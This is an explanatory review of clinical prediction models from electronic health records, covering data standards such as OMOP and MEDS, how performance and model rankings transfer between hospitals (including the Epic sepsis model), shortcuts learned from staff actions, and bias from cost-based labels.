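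OMOP covers the first two layers and part of the third, but each hospital has to convert its own data. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, note that this typically takes clinicians, data managers and database engineers, which is hard for small hospitals, and that it can introduce errors. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) examines how well OMOP can represent 198 templates from openEHR, another standard for health records, and finds areas where fine clinical detail loses some of its meaning. Two hospitals that both use OMOP may also have mapped the same test to different standard codes.

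FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a format for exchanging records between computer systems, such as those of a laboratory and a hospital ward. It fixes the structure of a message and has places for a code and a unit, but hospitals still have considerable freedom in what they put there. *An assessment of the European Patient Summary for clinical research* compares a FHIR-based patient summary with the needs of two cardiology projects that train AI models, and concludes that it would meet those needs with a few extensions. FHIR can also carry live data, which helps with availability, but only for results that have already been entered.

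MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, is much smaller. Arnrich, Choi and colleagues, in *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, introduced it at a 2024 workshop as a minimal format for machine learning. It turns a patient's record into a list of events in order of time. An invented example looks like this:

| Patient | Time | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 May, 08:10 | ADMISSION | |
| 17 | 3 May, 09:25 | CREATININE | 88.4 |
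| 17 | 3 May, 21:00 | FUROSEMIDE | 40 |

MEDS requires only the patient, the time and the code. These rows don't give the unit of the creatinine result, though a hospital may add a column for it. In slides titled *MEDS & OHDSI*, McDermott (2026), who leads the project, describes the code column as unconstrained, so another hospital could write "LAB_0417" for the same test. Marfoglia, Jhee and Coulet (2026), in *Clinical Data Goes MEDS?*, describe MEDS as a data-format specification and work on adding formal meanings to it. MEDS therefore solves the first layer but doesn't standardise codes or units. The time column helps with the fourth layer, provided it shows when a result reached the record and not when the nurse drew the blood.

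MEDS is designed for each hospital to train its own model on its own data, so hospitals need to share only the training code. If a model is trained on "LAB_0417" and used where that is the local name, the code needs no translation. The main paper on the standard, *MEDS: An Emerging Data Standard and Ecosystem for Health AI Research*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted MEDS, which complements OMOP rather than replacing it. Ready-made converters exist for both OMOP and FHIR. The same account describes MEDS as a tool for research, not for immediate use in hospitals.

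### Moving the task and the training recipe

Hospitals that each train their own model still have to predict the same outcome for the same kind of patient, or their results aren't comparable. Published descriptions of the patients and outcome are often too vague for another hospital to match them. McDermott's slides cite a 2017 attempt to rebuild the datasets of 38 experiments, all of which used the public MIMIC records. In half of them, the rebuilt dataset was 25% larger or smaller than the published one.

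ACES, a program for extracting groups of patients, addresses this by splitting each task into a local part and a shared part. Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, call the local part predicates. These specify which codes at a given hospital count as an admission, a discharge or a death. The shared part is a set of time windows that stays the same everywhere. For death in hospital, their example works like this:

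1. Start from each admission.
2. Use as input everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission, and require at least five events.
3. Keep only admissions with no discharge, death or new admission in the first 48 hours.
4. Find the next discharge or death. If it is a death, the label is positive.

ACES works on any dataset in MEDS format. A second hospital replaces only the three predicates, but staff have to extract predicates from free-text notes by hand.

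The example also shows that a portable definition can depend on information that is unavailable when the model runs. The input ends at 24 hours, but step 3 removes everyone who leaves or dies before 48 hours. A doctor who runs the model at 24 hours cannot know which patients those will be, so she would apply it to some patients of a kind excluded from its training data. Jeanselme and colleagues avoid this in their own task by predicting at 48 hours for patients who are still in hospital then.

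MEDS-DEV is a benchmark built on these pieces. Researchers contribute a task definition in ACES or a training recipe for a model. People with access to a hospital's data then convert the data to MEDS, extract the task, train the model and score it locally, so they can share the scores without sharing the records. According to its documentation, MEDS-DEV tests training recipes and does not currently test whether a model trained at one site works at another. It would therefore not have uncovered the problem with MOTOR's published weights, since each site would train MOTOR afresh. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and its main score is the AUROC. Its website still describes the results as not final.

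Local work remains even with a shared interface. Pollet and McDermott ran their twelve entries through MEDS-DEV on two datasets. For models that require particular inputs, they had to write a file for each dataset mapping its events to those inputs as closely as possible. Some of their clinical tasks also differ between the datasets because the hospitals did not record the same events.

### Mapping the codes or reading their descriptions

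A hospital that wants to use an existing model without retraining it can deal with unfamiliar codes in two ways. It can map its codes to the vocabulary the model was trained on, or choose a model that works from the text description of each event.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes mapping codes on a large scale. Its team first applied official conversion tables, then mappings proposed by a language model, then approximate text matching. They kept only mappings of medium or high confidence and left the remaining codes unchanged. A trained model with a fixed vocabulary cannot use these unmapped codes.

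The alternative is to pass a phrase such as "Measurement: creatinine" through a language model that turns text into a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a new name for a familiar test should get numbers close to those of the old name. *GenHPF* (2022) tested an early version on 12 tasks and three datasets with different structures. Its AUROC (on a scale of 100) was 1.2 points higher than that of models with inputs chosen by experts when trained on all the datasets together, and 2.6 points higher when transferred from one dataset to another. On a single dataset, the results were about equal.

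Hur and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven public datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. For the mapping approach, they used 48 variables experts had chosen for an earlier benchmark, and matched them by hand in the three datasets the benchmark did not cover. For the text approach, they turned every event into words and used a language model to translate any Dutch or German into English. The table shows the average AUROC.

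| Approach | One model per dataset | One model for all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 mapped variables | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Text descriptions | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling the data made the mapped model slightly worse and the text model better. The text model's lead of 0.014 is more than twice the variation between repeated runs, but the comparison is not quite fair to mapping, because the text model could search a patient's whole record, including events before intensive care, while the mapped model had 48 variables. Some of the gain may come from this extra information, although discarding information is arguably the main fault of mapping. When the researchers adapted a model to a new dataset with only 10% of its training data, the two approaches did about equally well.

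Guo and colleagues trained two models with the same design on records from SickKids in Toronto. One used a fixed vocabulary, and the other, PORTER, used text descriptions of events. They then moved both to MIMIC, which covers adults in Boston. Although both hospitals' data were already in OMOP's vocabulary, the fixed-vocabulary model had to drop 69% of the events, while PORTER dropped none. The fixed vocabulary consisted of codes combined with details such as a range of values, and most of the Boston combinations had not occurred in Toronto. PORTER's average AUROC over 36 tasks was 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the fixed-vocabulary model and 0.848 for a model trained on Boston data from the start. The researchers fitted a small new classifier for each task on Boston patients, so neither model could be used there without local training data.

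Text represents numbers poorly. When Guo and colleagues wrote each laboratory value into its description, the AUROC in Boston was 0.801, no better than the 0.804 they got without the values. PORTER reaches 0.823 because it handles values separately. It scales each result to the laboratory's reference range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper. If the normal range for creatinine is 0.6 to 1.2 mg/dL, a result of 1.0 mg/dL becomes 0.67. In µmol/L, the same result is 88.4 and the range is 53 to 106, which also gives 0.67. Where there is no reference range, PORTER uses the logarithm of the raw value, which depends on the unit, so 1.0 becomes 0.10 and 88.4 becomes 0.64.

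Text descriptions have other drawbacks. Hur and colleagues warn that translation errors may distort rare clinical terms, and the result depends on which language model encodes the descriptions. Mapping is slower, but a pharmacist or laboratory specialist can check and correct a mapping table much more easily than the numbers a language model assigns to a phrase. Mapping by hand is the obvious choice for a calculator with nine inputs, such as VOCAL-Penn. For a model that reads the whole record, text descriptions seem better, as long as another method handles the laboratory values.

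### How to measure it

The simplest measure is the share of a hospital's data that the model can use:

Coverage = events the model can read / all events in the record

Only 1,153 of the 36,524 distinct event descriptions in the Boston data (3%) also occurred in the Toronto data, but the fixed-vocabulary model could read 31% of the events, probably because the shared descriptions are common. The share of events a model can read is a poor guide to its performance. The fixed-vocabulary model was only 0.013 behind PORTER despite losing 69% of events, whereas a model that depends heavily on creatinine could become useless without that one input, even if it could read 99% of events. A hospital should therefore check the most important inputs one by one, and count a laboratory result as readable only if its unit is known.

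The second measure is the change in score after mapping, ideally on the same patients, so that only the data format differs. Guo and colleagues did this by replacing the standard names in the SickKids records with the hospital's own. PORTER's average AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848, while a model trained on the hospital's own names reached 0.873. They report that PORTER recovered 97.1% of the locally trained model's AUROC, but this overstates the recovery because guessing scores 0.5. Counted from 0.5, it recovered about 93%. Comparing scores at two hospitals cannot isolate the effect of the names, because the patients differ too.

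The third measure is how many staff hours it takes to get the first correct predictions from a model after receiving it. Studies hardly ever report this, although it may matter most to a small hospital. The nearest figure comes from the *NEJM AI* paper, in which projects using MEDS needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. Lines of code don't measure staff hours directly, and they leave out the time a clinician spends deciding which of six local codes means "creatinine in blood".

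The programming may be becoming the easy part. Pollet and McDermott had an AI coding agent re-implement each of their twelve entries, with human review, though they caution that the results may contain errors. Before the full runs, each implementation had to find a signal they had planted in artificial data, and find nothing when they shuffled the labels. A hospital could run the same test on any model it installs. The test would catch format errors, but not measurements in the wrong unit.

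Papers occasionally report coverage and the change in score, but many models are never tested at a second hospital. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 and found that 74% used private data or did not share code. The true figure is probably lower, since a manual check showed that their search missed many public datasets. A hospital can't install a model that it can't obtain, and the same check found that only 23% of 30 papers shared code.

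### Whether this is the hospital's problem

One might object that interoperability depends on hospitals' computer systems, not on the models. If a hospital's records are disorganised, every model will be hard to run there, so a comparison of models can leave interoperability out.

The objection holds for work that all the models share. A hospital converts its data to OMOP or MEDS only once for all the models it tries, so the conversion gives no reason to prefer one of them.

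Models often differ in how easily they can run on another hospital's data. At Columbia, the same researchers could run the published Mamba model on their records but not the published MOTOR. In the Boston data, one model lost 69% of the events and the other lost none. The hospital's systems were the same in each comparison, and the difference came from what the developers had documented or how they had designed the input.

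Models also differ in the types of data they need. Of the six foundation models that Jeanselme and colleagues compared, MOTOR, Llama and Mamba use every type in the record. CEHR-GPT uses demographics, visits, diagnoses, procedures and drugs but no laboratory results, so it cannot make the creatinine mistake. A hospital that wants a finished model and has poorly documented laboratory units could reasonably prefer one like CEHR-GPT, although it ranked behind MOTOR on discrimination.

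For a hospital that trains its own models, the objection is much stronger. Pollet and McDermott's best entry uses gradient-boosted trees on a very wide table, with columns built from whatever codes the hospital uses, which takes some extra memory. Codes and units then matter only if they are inconsistent within the hospital. The fourth layer still applies, because a model trained on the hospital's own past records can also depend on data that arrive too late.

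## Generalisability: whether performance and rankings hold elsewhere

A model that can read a second hospital's data may still predict badly there. Generalisability is whether performance holds at other hospitals, for other kinds of patient and in later years at the same hospital. If it doesn't, the winning model's score at one hospital will be a poor guide to its performance at the next. Performance may also drop more for some models than for others, so that the best model at one hospital is not the best elsewhere.

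### Internal, temporal and external validation

Internal validation, such as the ten-fold cross-validation in the Medicare comparison, tests a model on held-out patients from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. It can detect a model that has memorised its training cases, but not one that depends on local habits of care, because the same habits shaped the test patients' care.

External validation tests a finished model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. Temporal validation, which uses patients from a later period at the same hospitals, is therefore a mild form of external validation. However, researchers usually use "external validation" to mean a test at another hospital.

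In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues used internal and temporal validation on the records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom. They tuned five kinds of model by cross-validation on operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested them on operations from 2017 to early 2019. Every model got worse over time, as did EuroSCORE II, a standard risk calculator for heart surgery. But XGBoost and the random forest performed best in both kinds of validation, and EuroSCORE II worst. The study ranks models by an average of five measures, including the F1 score, so XGBoost's lead over the random forest (0.728 against 0.727) means very little.

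### Why a score changes between hospitals

One cause is a different mix of patients, which can lower the AUROC even if the model's predicted risk is right for every patient. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the original model sorted them into high-, middle- and low-risk groups and had an AUROC of 0.825. Suppose a specialist hospital sees the same high- and middle-risk groups but none of the 410 low-risk patients, because their family doctors never refer them. The predicted risks are as accurate as before, but the AUROC falls to 0.74 because the pairs that were easiest to rank are gone. A hospital with many nearly healthy patients would get a higher AUROC from the same model. A calibration plot helps distinguish this harmless kind of change from a real fault.

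The same sign can also mean something different in another group of patients. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI agent to build a score that predicts which children have a brain injury after a blow to the head, using five yes-or-no questions answered from emergency notes. The score had an AUROC of 0.90 overall, but 0.93 at the Oakland campus of a California children's hospital and 0.71 at its Mission Bay campus. The most important question, whether the child had lost consciousness, separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. Oakland is a referral centre for serious injuries, while Mission Bay sees a broader mix of children.

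The dataset held three Oakland patients for every one from Mission Bay, so the overall score mostly reflected Oakland. When the team gave the campuses equal weight in training, the AUROC at Mission Bay rose to 0.80 and Oakland's stayed at 0.93. That improvement is less certain than the original gap because only 304 children had a brain injury. If a quarter of them came from Mission Bay, the standard error of its AUROC could be as high as 0.06. Both campuses supplied training patients, so this was not an external validation, and the drop could be larger at a hospital that supplied none.

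Performance can also change between sites because staff record data differently. If nurses on one ward take blood pressure every hour and those on another take it twice a day, twelve readings since the morning are routine on the first ward but a sign that staff are worried on the second. A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient doesn't have the disease, or that a doctor elsewhere wrote it down in a different record.

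The last cause is a shortcut, where a model learns from what staff have already done and not from the patient's state. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried. They order it for 80 of the 100 patients who later deteriorate and for 90 of the 900 who don't. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered, not its result, has an AUROC of 0.85 there. At a hospital that tests every patient on admission, the same model has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

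### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted version 1, a form of logistic regression. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the developer's results with a 2021 external validation by Andrew Wong and others. The developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations.

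*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external validations of version 1 range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and part of this spread probably arises because some researchers evaluate it once per hospital stay while others evaluate every score, which is a harder test. The developer's and Wong's figures may also differ because they use different definitions of sepsis. The gap between 0.63 and 0.76 therefore does not show exactly how much performance the model lost when it was used elsewhere.

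Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as gradient-boosted trees trained locally, whereas version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it on its own past patients. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The table shows the results from the four systems.

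| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the AUROC held up. The higher values at Emory and MetroHealth may be partly due to easier patients, since half of the encounters there lasted less than about five hours, and a short emergency visit for a minor problem is easy to rank as low-risk. The warning threshold did not transfer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

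When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour until a blood count is available. The study followed this advice, which excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, so the AUROCs do not measure performance in those patients.

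Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently on the same patients and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 beat it at every site and every threshold, so a comparison at any one of the four systems would have picked the better version for the other three, even though version 2's AUROC varied by 0.10 between sites. Only version 2 had been tuned locally, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the new method from that of tuning. The tuning also makes this a temporal validation at each site, which does not show how version 2 would perform at a hospital that used it untuned. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

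### Predictions that repeat the staff's suspicions

The early Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics for a feverish patient often suspects sepsis already, so a warning based on the order comes too late to give her new information.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well models perform with such information alone, using about 42.9 million hospital stays at 973 US hospitals. Their neural networks used information known on admission, such as age, and the first day's charges, which list the tests, drugs and services that staff ordered. The inputs included no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares the networks' AUROCs with those of published models that used the full record.

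| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Measured as AUROC above 0.5, the charges gave between 78% and 89% of the full-record performance. The comparison is rough, since the published models came from 216,221 patients at two hospitals. It probably understates what the charges could do, because a patient admitted at 11.30 pm had only half an hour of charges, while the published models had 24 hours of data. The result shows that full-record models could get most of their performance from the staff's actions, though it doesn't prove that they do. A high AUROC is no evidence against such dependence.

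The timing of a test can be more informative than its result, because a blood test in the middle of the night usually means that someone was worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual hours were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts.

Models can also learn shortcuts from clinical notes. The first version of Feng and colleagues' head-injury score added points if the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, regardless of the child's result. It also included a question about bleeding in the brain, which doctors normally learn about from a scan, and some children had arrived from other hospitals already scanned and diagnosed. The clinicians noticed both problems by reading the score's five questions, which they could not have done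 with a model that has thousands of inputs.

Yang and colleagues argue that neither checks for leaked future data nor external validation will catch a shortcut of this kind. The antibiotic order was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so no future data leaked. And if doctors at the second hospital order tests for the same reasons as those at the first, the model will do well there too. The article is a viewpoint with no new data, but its remedy can be tested. It proposes that developers first decide at what stage of care the model is meant to help, then score only the predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected the condition, such as a blood culture order.

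On such a test, version 2 of the Epic model seems to depend on the shortcut much less than version 1. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 without the predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment. For version 2, Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Excluding predictions also changes which patients and scores count, so neither drop shows exactly how much the model depends on the shortcut.

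A model whose predictions depend on what staff do can still be useful. A manager who wants to know how many beds will be free next week doesn't care whether the forecast comes from patients' blood tests or doctors' orders. But this dependence is a problem if the model is meant to warn doctors of something they haven't noticed, or if it is used in a hospital with different routines.

### Moving a pretrained network

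Linear probing is a compromise between installing a finished model and training a new one. A hospital takes someone else's pretrained network and fits only the classifier on its own patients. The network's developers hope it has learned general patterns of illness, which should be the same everywhere.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested this with the published Mamba network from Stanford. They fitted a new classifier at Columbia for each task and compared it with the same kind of network pretrained at Columbia. The Stanford network did worse on every task, at every number of labelled patients they report. It also did worse than FoMoH's baseline of conventional models. The imported network was therefore no help to a hospital like Columbia, where gradient-boosted trees would have been better and simpler.

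The researchers suggest that differences in recording habits explain part of the loss. Columbia's patients had records on an average of 118.4 separate days per year of observation, compared with 28.6 for Stanford's, but Stanford's patients had about twice as many laboratory results per year (1,718 against 817). The Stanford figures come from EHRSHOT, a public subset of 6,739 patients, and the network was trained on a much larger set, so the real gap may be different. Mamba may also be unusually sensitive to such differences because it receives the order of events but no ages or dates, and so has no direct way to tell whether they happened over a week or a year.

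The experiment covers one network and one pair of hospitals, and other attempts have had better results. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* describes EHR-FM, which was pretrained on more than 5 million patients from Taiwan and several US states, with their medical codes translated into shared vocabularies. The researchers then adapted it to EHRSHOT using 1 to 128 positive examples for each of six diagnoses, including heart attack, lupus and pancreatic cancer. EHR-FM beat CLMBR, a foundation model pretrained on 2.6 million of Stanford's own patients.

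These results are compatible. Jeanselme and colleagues compared the same kind of network with and without local pretraining, so their experiment isolates the performance lost by moving a network. EHR-FM and CLMBR differ in design and training data as well as origin, so EHR-FM could have lost as much by moving and still performed better. Its team also found that when data were limited, adding translated records from another health system helped more than reusing records from a single system. PORTER, the text-based model from Toronto, falls between the two cases because it did only slightly worse in Boston than a model trained there. A hospital that can pretrain its own network will probably do better with it than with an imported one of the same kind, but an imported network trained on more patients from more places may be better still. Hospitals with few labelled patients have the most reason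 to try an imported network.

### Whether the ranking of methods transfers

To choose the better method, researchers need only the ranking of methods, not their scores, to hold from one hospital to the next. Pollet and McDermott give the best evidence that it does. They compared the average AUROC of twelve entries in four settings, the clinical and the random tasks at a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV) and at Northwestern in Chicago (NWICU). For each pair of settings, they counted how many of the 66 pairs of entries had the same entry ahead in both. Between 76% and 92% did, compared with about half if the rankings were unrelated, and the agreement was better than chance in every comparison.

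The rankings agree even more closely across hospitals on clinical tasks, the comparison a hospital would care about most. By average score on these tasks, 59 of the 66 pairs of entries (89%) were in the same order at Boston and Northwestern, although all twelve entries scored 0.04 to 0.11 lower at Northwestern. The lowest agreement, 76%, was between the clinical and random tasks at Northwestern, so changing the kind of task altered the order more than changing the hospital did.

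The top of the ranking was the most stable part. The gradient-boosted trees on a very wide table, which came first on average in every setting, were also the best entry on 18 of the 20 clinical tasks. On the other two, kidney injury and low platelet count at Northwestern, their AUROC was 0.015 and 0.003 lower than that of gradient-boosted trees on a small set of inputs chosen by clinicians. If Northwestern had adopted the winner from Boston, it would have lost at most 0.015 of AUROC on any task, which is well within the sampling error for a task with 79 cases. Extra testing of discrimination at Northwestern would therefore have been almost no use.

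This is a good argument for comparing methods on performance alone, and the other studies support it. The best methods for heart surgery in 2012 to 2016 were still the best in 2017 to 2019, and version 2 of the Epic model beat version 1 at all four health systems. A likely reason is that flaws in a hospital's data affect every method alike.

Rankings hold less well below first place. On single clinical tasks, 15.2% of comparisons in Boston and 16.7% at Northwestern (about 100 and 110 of 660) went against the same hospital's average order. On the random tasks, the figures were 8.3% and 10.9%. The fine-tuned version of MOTOR came third on the clinical tasks in Boston but sixth at Northwestern, while the trees with clinician-chosen inputs came sixth in Boston and third at Northwestern. So if a hospital can't use the winner, for instance because it takes too long to train, another hospital's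 ranking is a poor guide to the next best model.

Some of the reversals follow a pattern. Pollet and McDermott found that the ranking of methods on a task at one hospital, such as predicting readmission, was closer to the ranking on the same task at the other hospital than to the ranking on a different task. The average rank correlation was 0.60 for matching tasks and 0.44 for mismatched ones. A hospital that wants to predict readmission should therefore give studies of readmission more weight than an average over ten tasks.

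Pollet and McDermott trained every method afresh at each hospital, so their experiment does not show whether the ranking of finished models holds when they move to another hospital. A hospital that buys such models needs to know this, and there is little evidence on it. In the lactate example, a model that relied on test orders could rank first at the hospital where it was trained and last at a hospital that tests everybody. If each hospital had trained its own model, the second hospital's model would have learned to ignore the orders.

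### Two rankings on the same Boston records

Model rankings did not hold even between two studies of the same dataset, MIMIC-IV. In the FoMoH benchmark, Jeanselme and colleagues found that MOTOR discriminated better than the best conventional model, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.76. Pollet and McDermott found the opposite on their clinical tasks, with 0.86 for the wide-table tree models and 0.83 for MOTOR after fine-tuning.

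Two tasks are close to the same in both studies, which makes it possible to see where the scores part.

| Task on MIMIC-IV | Study | Conventional model | MOTOR, linear probing | MOTOR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | FoMoH | 0.750 | 0.736 | not reported |
| Readmission within 30 days | Twelve-method comparison | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| Long hospital stay | FoMoH | 0.774 | 0.806 | not reported |
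| Long hospital stay | Twelve-method comparison | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.808 |

Both studies find that the conventional model beats MOTOR on readmission. They disagree on long stays because the conventional model scores 0.045 higher in Pollet and McDermott's study, while MOTOR scores about 0.80 in both. Their definitions of the task differ. FoMoH predicts whether the whole stay will exceed seven days, whereas Pollet and McDermott predict, 48 hours after admission, whether the patient will be discharged within the next seven days. But if the different definition made the task easier, it should have helped MOTOR too.

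Part of the conflict is probably due to differences in how strong the conventional models were. Both studies trained XGBoost on tables built with the MEDS-Tab software. Pollet and McDermott's table for MIMIC-IV had almost 6 million columns, covering every code in the records. Jeanselme and colleagues let their tuning procedure drop codes that appeared fewer than a chosen number of times, with a cut-off anywhere from 10 to a million, so some of their tables may have been much narrower. They also trained on at most 100,000 records per task. Pollet and McDermott's training set for readmission was probably well over 100,000 discharges, since the test set alone had about 54,000. Models trained on very wide tables benefit more than most from extra training records, because many of the columns describe rare events.

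The choice of tasks also matters. Seven of Pollet and McDermott's ten clinical tasks in Boston look no more than 48 hours ahead, and most of them concern intensive care. FoMoH's six tasks include three diagnoses over the following year, and MOTOR had a large lead on two of them, stroke (0.731 against 0.688) and fatty liver disease (0.725 against 0.650). MOTOR is pretrained on the timing of future codes, which ought to help most with distant events. Pollet and McDermott's results on random tasks in Boston fit this idea. Fine-tuned MOTOR beat the wide-table trees on all five tasks that looked at least 30 days ahead, while the trees did better on three of the five that looked one or two days ahead. However, the margins were tiny, at most 0.007.

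Fine-tuning can't explain the conflict. FoMoH's ranking used linear probing, while Pollet and McDermott also fine-tuned MOTOR, which raised its average on the Boston clinical tasks by 0.02. This should have helped MOTOR in their study, yet it lost there. Their AI coding agent is also unlikely to have built a faulty MOTOR, because the two studies' scores for MOTOR on long stays are so close.

The conflict shows that the agreement of 76% to 92% depends on one team running the same code at both hospitals. A different team, which put a different amount of effort into the conventional model and predicted different outcomes, got a different winner from the same hospital's records. In published comparisons, the choice of research team may matter more than the choice of hospital. Running the six-million-column trees on FoMoH's tasks would help explain the conflict. If the trees beat MOTOR there too,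 the baseline was too weak, and if they don't, the right method depends on how far ahead the hospital wants to predict.

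## Bias: whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients

An overall score averages over a hospital's patients, so a model can score well and still predict badly for some of them. Bias here means systematically worse predictions or decisions for some groups, such as women, older people or an ethnic minority. Every model does slightly worse for some group by chance, so one small difference does not show bias.

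### Where bias comes from

The simplest source of bias is having too few patients from a group in the training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a group that makes up 2% of the patients adds little to that total. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, warns that training therefore favours the majority and suppresses warning signs specific to small groups. Developers can collect data from more patients in the group or give the existing patients extra weight, which is how the head-injury score for children improved at its smaller campus.

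Bias also arises when hospitals measure the inputs less well for some patients. A woman who sees a doctor once a year has fewer diagnoses and test results on record than an equally ill woman who goes every month, so a model that uses these records will tend to predict a lower risk for the first woman. Adding more patients like her to the training data doesn't solve this, because their records have the same gaps.

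The labels used to train a model may reflect unequal care. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, the records show the missed patients as healthy. A model trained on those records learns to predict who gets a diagnosis rather than who is ill. Biased labels are harder to detect than missing patients or poor measurements, because the test data contain the same error.

Disease rates can differ between groups without the model being biased. Older people die more often after surgery than younger people, so a good model predicts higher risks for them on average. The difference in predicted risk is bias only if it doesn't match the real difference in outcomes. In the heart transplant study, *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, one-year death rates among White, Black and Hispanic patients were within half a percentage point of each other,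 so they cannot explain why the AUROC differed between these groups. Comparisons are rarely this clear, because a low recorded rate of disease may mean that a group is healthier or that doctors test it less, and it is often impossible to tell which from the records alone.

### Two models and 1,000 sick patients

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease that a model is meant to find, 900 of them in group A and 100 in group B.

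| | Group A (900 sick) | Group B (100 sick) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 finds | 810 (90%) | 40 (40%) | 850 (85%) |
| Model 2 finds | 738 (82%) | 82 (82%) | 820 (82%) |
| Model 1 misses | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Model 2 misses | 162 | 18 | 180 |

A hospital that ranks the models by overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model finds, will choose model 1. But model 1 misses 60 sick patients in group B, while model 2 misses 18. Group B has a tenth of all the sick patients but 40% of those model 1 misses.

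Model 2 misses 72 more sick people in group A and 42 fewer in group B, so 30 more go without treatment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the more even result is worth the extra missed cases, and the overall score does not show this trade-off.

The hospital could avoid the choice by using model 1 for group A and model 2 for group B, which would find 892 of the 1,000. But staff would need to know each patient's group, and the hospital may have legal or ethical reasons not to choose a model based on a patient's race or sex.

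The overall ranking also depends on the mix of patients. If group B made up a fifth of the sick patients, model 1 would find 80% of all sick patients and model 2 would still find 82%. Model 2 ranks higher once group B makes up more than 16% of the sick patients.

### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known case of a biased label is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients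 above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for extra care automatically, and doctors considered the other patients above the 55th percentile for it.

The researchers linked each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure and blood sugar were also worse, which matters because a count of diagnoses depends on how often someone sees a doctor. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side of it were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

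The gap arose because the program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as most of the industry did. Sicker patients cost more on average, and insurers record costs carefully. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

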